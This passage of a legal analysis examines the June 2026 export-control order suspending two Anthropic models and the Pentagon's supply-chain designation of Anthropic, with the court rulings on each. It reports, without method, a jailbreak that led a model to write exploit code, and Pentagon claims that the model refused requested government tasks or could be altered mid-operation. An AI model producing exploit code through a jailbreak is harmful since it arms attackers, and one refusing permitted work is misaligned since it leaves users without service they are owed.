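To defend the broad order, the President would have to persuade a court that every large data center is a communication facility. If he did, he could argue that a 90-day ban on one use is milder than the closure Congress allowed. The order would still raise a major question, since it would apply a power over telephone and telegraph lines to a whole industry's computing. Justice Gorsuch would consider relaxing the major questions doctrine under a real threat of war, because the President would be acting partly as commander in chief. But the court would then return to an ordinary reading of "facility", and the developers would probably win on that reading.

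The narrow order could work in some cases. Suppose a hostile country was preparing for war and its agents were copying an American model through a data center's network connections while training continued. The President could proclaim a threat of war and close those connections for 30 days. Both the threat and the connections would fit the statute well. The order would cut off the agents, but training would stop only if the run depended on computers outside the building.

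## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut off two AI models for every customer worldwide. The order took effect within hours and is the closest the US government has come to halting AI training, although it restricted the use of finished models, not training. It rested on export law, which controls who may receive sensitive American technology. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so *Loper Bright* would not directly govern a challenge to the order.

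### Eighteen days offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), he ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

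Lutnick gave few facts in his letter. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, based on a copy of it, reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic understood the underlying concern to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

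The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so outsiders with the Amazon report could check the claim.

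Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in a statute. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026), though no federal statute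 requires a developer to get a model approved before releasing it.

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to vacate the order. Legion claims that the order exceeds the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on whether it was lawful. The government could argue that the withdrawal leaves the court nothing to decide. Legion could respond by citing the last paragraph of the June 30 letter, in which Commerce reserved the right to reconsider the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes that paragraph.

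### The words Commerce relied on

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses need an export license. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations, which let it notify a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that particular exports now need a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually for specific buyers. The June letter instead covered every foreign national in the world.

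Lutnick cited one section of the Act and one regulation, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The text of the first is in the U.S. Code, and BIS publishes the second. Both can be divided into a trigger, an object and discretionary wording:

| Provision | Trigger | Object | Discretionary wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act | The government has identified an emerging or foundational technology as essential to national security | Export, reexport or in-country transfer of that technology | "appropriate controls", including interim ones "as appropriate" |
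| Section 744.22(b) of the regulations | A risk of use by military intelligence in certain countries | Specific exports, reexports or in-country transfers of items the regulations cover | "unacceptable risk" |

The section of the Act uses the word "appropriate" and names the official who must apply it: "the Secretary shall establish appropriate controls". Mulvey would probably count that as a delegation. Thapar might not, because the provision lacks a word such as "judgment" or "finds". The phrase "unacceptable risk" also calls for judgment, but BIS wrote it, and an agency cannot use its own regulation to give itself discretion that Congress withheld.

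The trigger is a bigger problem for Commerce because Section 4817(b)(1) covers only technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

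According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because "is informed" letters do not require the sign-off from other departments that license applications do. His answer does not fully address the House members' question, which was about an earlier step, the identification of the technology. Congress allowed interim controls by letter, which suggests that it expected Commerce to act before writing full regulations, but the section applies those controls, like the full regulations, to identified technology. Unless some earlier identification covered the two models, the failure to identify them looks like the clearest defect in the order.

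### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce also had to frame the order as a control on exports. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, which makes it difficult to treat that use as an export.

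The unsigned Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange is not a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access does not count because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The pending bill is weaker evidence that BIS lacks this power than a long record of rejected bills would be, since Congress may only want to remove doubt. Still, Chief Justice Roberts would probably mention it in an opinion like *West Virginia*.

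Commerce's best answer is distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training a copy of its abilities on the replies. If foreign laboratories can extract the technology that way, giving them access to the model starts to look like a release of the technology. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule.

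Rozenshtein, who calls the order's legal authority plausible, suggests another legal basis. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, so some of a model's answers might be controlled. This would justify blocking those answers. To justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them, which was the point in dispute. The Harvard essay also notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

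The government has a much stronger case with the weights, which both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay regard as technology. Customers never receive Fable 5's weights, but some of the engineers who train and repair a model work with them. The deemed-export rule is therefore a better fit for a developer's foreign staff than for the public.

### Outside the Administrative Procedure Act

With narrow exceptions, section 4821 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. Commerce can therefore issue most export controls without public comment, and a company cannot use the APA to challenge them as arbitrary and capricious. The exemption also covers section 706, the APA provision that *Loper Bright* relied on.

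Losing arbitrary-and-capricious review may have hurt Anthropic more than losing *Loper Bright*. A judge applying that standard could have asked why a risk from the military intelligence services of a few countries justified barring Canadians, and why Commerce restricted Fable 5 but not other models that could reportedly do the same thing. According to Anthropic, Commerce's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. Lutnick would have had to explain that as well, but section 4821 let him leave all these questions unanswered.

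Commerce does not necessarily get deference on the law. Section 706 did not apply to the President in the tariff case either, and the Supreme Court still interpreted the 1977 Act for itself. But a court would have to consider other precedents too.

### Ultra vires review after NRC v. Texas

A company that cannot use the APA can still ask for ultra vires review, but the Supreme Court described in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) how hard it is to win that way. The Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. The state and a local landowner challenged the license, but neither had become a party to the licensing proceeding, so they could not use the ordinary route to court. The Fifth Circuit threw out the license anyway. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, without deciding whether the Commission had the power to grant the license.

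Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that an ultra vires claim succeeds only if the agency went entirely beyond its delegated powers and acted "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. An arguable legal error is not enough. He compared the claim to a Hail Mary pass, a long, desperate throw at the end of a football game.

The standard example of a successful claim is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Congress had barred the National Labor Relations Board from putting professional employees in the same bargaining unit as other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The Board combined them without a vote.

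Under that standard, the argument that using a model is not an export would probably fail, although it might well win under *Loper Bright*. Commerce's reading is at least arguable, because distillation does happen and the regulations do not mention AI models served over the internet. The argument that Commerce skipped the identification step looks more promising, since Congress expressly required that step, but failing to take a required step is not quite the same as doing something the statute forbids.

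If a court applied *NRC v. Texas* strictly, the end of *Chevron* might hardly matter for export orders. Commerce would get roughly the deference that *Chevron* used to give agencies, and perhaps more. The court would uphold an arguable reading of the statute, even in a letter written without public comment, and the Secretary would not have to explain his choice.

The tariff ruling supports the opposite view, because the Court did not require the importers to identify a specific prohibition. A developer would argue that *NRC v. Texas* concerns people trying to bypass a review procedure that Congress had provided, while export law provides none. The government would answer that Congress left review out deliberately, and that importers, unlike developers, have a trade court with express jurisdiction over their disputes. No ruling settles the point, but the developer's argument seems somewhat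 better, because otherwise Commerce could in effect set the limits of its own power.

A company could also ignore the order and challenge it when the government tried to impose a penalty. In a criminal case, the judge would have to decide independently what the law forbids. Few companies would take that risk, and Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, complied the same day.

Constitutional claims do not depend on the APA. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights in the separate dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic might have made a similar argument about the export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the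 order. But such a claim depends on evidence of a bad motive, so it would not help a developer that officials stopped out of honest concern. The developer also could not simply recast its statutory argument as a constitutional one, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton* that an official who exceeds statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution.

### Stopping a run through its foreign staff

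The June order did not forbid training. American citizens and permanent residents at Anthropic could keep working on existing and new models. But the company's other foreign employees could not lawfully use either restricted model without a license for two weeks, and the restriction on Fable 5 lasted four days longer. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. Mayer Brown warns more broadly that foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems could trigger license requirements.

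Commerce could use this to attempt something close to the narrow order. It could require one developer to get a license before any foreign national receives the weights or technical details of a named run, and then grant no licenses for 30 days. The run might stall if most of the engineers who keep it going are foreign nationals, but it would continue if the developer has enough American staff. The government's legal position would be stronger than in June because the order would cover weights rather than customers' access, but the missing identification step could still be a problem.

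An order that only told the developer to stop training would be much weaker, because American engineers who train a model on American computers export nothing. Nor would the training count as an "in-country transfer", which in export law means a change of user or use within a foreign country. The word "appropriate" would not extend the Secretary's authority to training either. It lets the Secretary choose among controls on exports, just as "deems necessary" let President Ford choose among ways of adjusting imports.

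On an ordinary reading of the Act, a developer would easily win the argument that Commerce cannot halt domestic training, because Congress never gave it that power. The argument might be harder to win under *NRC v. Texas*, because Congress never specifically prohibited such a halt. A judge would probably be reluctant to let an agency claim every power that Congress has not forbidden, but 30 days is a short time to get a ruling.

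The broad order has a partial precedent in export law. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. If a later administration revived it, developers would struggle to characterize it as domestic regulation, and Kavanaugh's argument for keeping the major questions doctrine out of foreign affairs would be at its strongest. But such a rule limits who may receive the weights and would let every developer continue training.

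To turn the June order into something like the broad order, Commerce would have to bar foreign staff from every large run in the country for 90 days. A court would have good reason to treat that as a major question, because it would disrupt a whole industry under a section that Commerce had never used before June 2026, according to an expert Reuters consulted. The ban would also be poorly targeted, since the developers with the fewest foreign engineers would lose the least, however dangerous their models were.

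### Heath's argument about discretion that avoids the courts

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had issued an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models and set up a voluntary system instead. Under that system, the National Security Agency would use a classified process to decide which models under development count as "covered frontier models", and their developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners".

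The legal scholar Heath, in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, sees this as part of a wider way of governing, in which the executive relies on broad discretion and avoids rulemaking and, as far as possible, the courts. He points out that the President invoked no statute, and expects that courts would have immediately blocked a mandatory system created on that basis. A voluntary system gives companies no command to challenge, and the leading developers have reason to join because a circle of trusted partners can protect them from competitors. The government and the developers could even agree to keep a model from the public indefinitely.

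Heath contrasts the voluntary framework with export controls, which companies obey under threat of penalties. The two became harder to separate after June 12. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the path in the executive order. Spencer Fane concludes that such export-control directives make the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

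Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, gives the executive order more credit. In CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, he says the order correctly rejects formal licensing, though he worries about the government's growing role in choosing trusted partners. His reading suggests an answer to Heath, that a company free to refuse is not really being regulated, but Kessler's remark makes that answer less convincing.

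An export letter is a weaker threat against training than against release, because it can cut off a model's users but cannot lawfully stop American staff from building the model. A developer that hopes to sell the finished model abroad might still agree to pause a training run if officials asked. OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners in June 2026 after the White House asked it to.

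## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

No court is known to have ruled on the export order, but two courts have ruled on an earlier national-security measure against the same company. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes. A federal judge in California held one designation unlawful in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September. Neither statute lets the government stop AI training, but the rulings are the best evidence of how judges treat a broad security power when an official uses it against a single AI developer.

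### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to allow it "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to accept and said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act against it.

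Anthropic refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation reached Anthropic on March 4.

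### What the Secretary had to find

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress feared attacks on military computer systems through a global supply chain. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or built into weapons. He must first find in writing that the exclusion is "necessary to protect national security" because it lowers supply chain risk. He must also determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available to reduce such supply chain risk", and tell committees of Congress which measures he considered and why they would not work.

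The statute would probably satisfy Thapar's strict test for a delegation because it lets the Secretary decide whether action is necessary. But Congress also defined the trigger, a supply chain risk, as "the risk that an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a national security system.

The second designation, which Anthropic challenged directly in the D.C. Circuit, rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713). The Act's definition is similar but looser, covering "any person" instead of "an adversary", and anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product.

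Section 3252 also bars federal courts from reviewing actions taken "under such authority" if the government limits disclosure of its determination. Lawfare argued that the bar might protect only the decision to keep information secret, and that Anthropic had several ways around it in any case. The government later filed its whole record publicly, and Lin reviewed the designation. A similar clause in a statute authorizing a halt would give officials a strong reason to classify the evidence.

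### The March injunction

Anthropic sued on March 9, and Lin blocked all three measures on March 26. According to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), the Pentagon's lawyers said at the hearing that Anthropic's attempt to limit military use had made it untrustworthy, and that the company could, in theory, update Claude in a way that endangered national security.

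Lin called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" in her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. She also found the designation "likely both contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". Her injunction restored the situation that existed before February 27, but the Pentagon could still lawfully switch to another supplier. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay.

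The injunction came 27 days after the two posts, much faster than the ruling on the Michigan power plant. But if Hegseth had announced a 30-day halt to a training run on February 27, an injunction that took as long would have come with only three days of the halt left, too late to help the developer much.

### Three grounds for the August ruling

On August 27, Lin made her conclusions final. She ruled against the designation on three grounds, each sufficient on its own: the government had exceeded its authority under the statute, its reasons were unsound, and it had punished Anthropic for its speech.

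The easiest issue was Hegseth's order to military contractors. Section 3252 lets him exclude a supplier from certain contracts, but it does not let him forbid private companies from dealing with each other. The government conceded that no statute authorized the order and argued instead that the post had no legal effect. Lin rejected that argument because the Secretary had plainly stated a final decision and could enforce it by quietly refusing contracts to companies that ignored it. An official who announces a halt online should therefore expect a court to review the announcement as written.

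The designation failed because Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She reasoned that if a supplier became an "adversary" by insisting on contract terms, the limits on the Secretary's discretion would be meaningless. The Secretary also had not followed the required steps. His written determination repeated the statutory phrase about less intrusive measures, but nothing in the record discussed any. Six identical letters to Congress omitted the discussion too. The Pentagon's own regulations required a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, provided it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

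On the second ground, arbitrary-and-capricious review, the record consisted mainly of a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael warned in it that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued instead that the real danger was a "poisoned" future version, but the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to deploy it. Michael had also emailed Anthropic on March 4, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin relied on the Supreme Court's 2019 decision about the census citizenship question to conclude that the stated reasons were a pretext.

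The retaliation ground was constitutional. It required Anthropic to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures, and the government's own documents supported this. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic had held the same position for two years, during which it received a top-secret facility clearance and steady praise.

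She also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice of the evidence and no chance to answer before acting. Officials may skip these protections in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but a general reference to national security was not enough to justify skipping them here.

Lin analyzed the President's order differently. The APA does not bind the President, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that he had acted without any legal authority, partly because of *Dalton*. She stopped agencies from carrying out the order because it violated the First and Fifth Amendments. The order might well have survived if the motive had not been hostile and Anthropic had received notice.

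### The deference the government asked for

The government argued that predicting supply-chain risk is within the Pentagon's special expertise, so review "must be most deferential". It did not rely mainly on its reading of the statute, which was sensible because *Loper Bright* left deference on facts and predictions largely unchanged.

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she decided for herself what the definition covers. She then held that the designation failed "even according maximum deference", because the government had given no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its models. On the constitutional claims, she held that a court cannot defer to the government's view of what the First Amendment protects.

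The judge's opinion mentions neither *Loper Bright* nor the major questions doctrine. *Chevron* deference would not have changed the outcome, because the Pentagon adopted its reading of the statute in a hurried memo about one company.

### The D.C. Circuit's opposite result

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the second designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. In May, the government told the court that Hegseth had acted well within his statutory discretion, as Setty (2026) reported in *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*.

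On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a risk covered by the 2018 Act. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes his reasoning. Restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure what the model would do. A critical defense system might therefore "fail to engage" when needed.

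Lin had considered the same incidents and given them little weight. The refusals affected a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned one use of Claude but had done nothing to stop it. The different definitions explain part of the disagreement. A model's open refusal of a task is poor evidence of sabotage by an adversary but better evidence that a supplier can affect how its product works. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the court did not require hostile or malicious intent.

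The definitions are only part of the explanation. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The D.C. Circuit still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also accepted Hegseth's finding that no measure short of immediate designation was reasonably available. On the First Amendment, Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Lin's account fits Michael's memo better, because Michael listed hostility in the press as a reason. But Katsas was reviewing only the designation, not the President's order or the ban on private dealings, and a limited exclusion looks less like punishment.

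Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, also criticizes the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

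The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In California, Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the section 3252 designation. The appeal from her March injunction had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The record that a narrow order would need

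The narrow order would have a good chance of avoiding the major questions doctrine, since it delays one company's project for 30 days. Anthropic's California case shows that the order could still fail, because a court would fix the boundaries of the statute and then examine the reasons for the order. Those are the second and third tasks Roberts gave judges in the delegation passage.

The boundaries would depend heavily on how Congress described the danger. Suppose testers found that a half-trained model could already break into power plants, and that nobody had tampered with it. A statute with section 3252's definition would not cover that finding, because no adversary has sabotaged anything. Even the looser definition in the 2018 Act requires a person who may interfere with a product, so evidence about the model alone would not satisfy either definition.

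If the statute did cover the danger, the government could do a good deal to prepare for a judge like Lin:

| What Lin found | What the record for a 30-day halt should contain |
|---|---|
| No articulable basis for fearing sabotage | Test results from the model in question, and an explanation of how it could cause harm |
| A memo written after the announcement | An assessment finished before anyone announced the halt |
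| No discussion of less intrusive measures | Reasons why closer monitoring, better security or a delayed release would not be enough |
| An assessment by the wrong official, who was also negotiating with the company | An assessment by the official whom the statute or regulations name |
| No notice or chance to respond | The evidence, sent to the developer with a short time to answer, or a specific reason why even a day's delay was dangerous |

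The order should also address its cost, as *Michigan v. EPA* requires when a statute uses a word like "appropriate". Officials could assemble all this in days if they had tested the model first. The central claim of Michael's memo was a bigger problem than its four-page length, and Anthropic could have corrected that claim if he had asked. The government also has to put its best reasons in the record at the start. In court, the Pentagon argued that ordinary procurement rules could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Lin pointed out that the memo had never mentioned this.

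A procedural mistake alone might not lead a court to end a halt before it expires. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had labeled Hesai, a technology company, a "Chinese military company" without proper notice, but it left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. Lin distinguished that case because, in Anthropic's case, the Pentagon had also violated the substance of section 3252. If a court sent a 30-day halt back for a better explanation without suspending it, the halt could last the full 30 days.

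### Buying software and banning training

Both designations concerned what the government and its contractors may buy. Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else. Lin herself said that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and the D.C. Circuit's deference partly reflects the military's need to control its own systems. A halt would restrict what a private company does with its own computers. The government should not expect more freedom to impose that restriction than it has as a customer, so the September ruling is weaker support for a halt than it first appears.

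Lin's ruling is also an imperfect guide because the evidence of retaliation was unusually plain. The President and Hegseth had insulted the company in the posts that announced the measures, which probably made her less willing to believe their later explanations. A judge who trusted the officials might have accepted the thin memo. But the failure to discuss less intrusive measures and the order to private contractors would have violated the statute regardless of motive.

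Neither statute would support the broad order or the narrow one, because they only authorize exclusion from government contracts. A designation could still pressure a developer into pausing a training run, as an export letter could. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect. To lawfully use the 2018 Act to press for a pause, the Pentagon would have to explain how an unfinished model threatens systems the Pentagon already uses.
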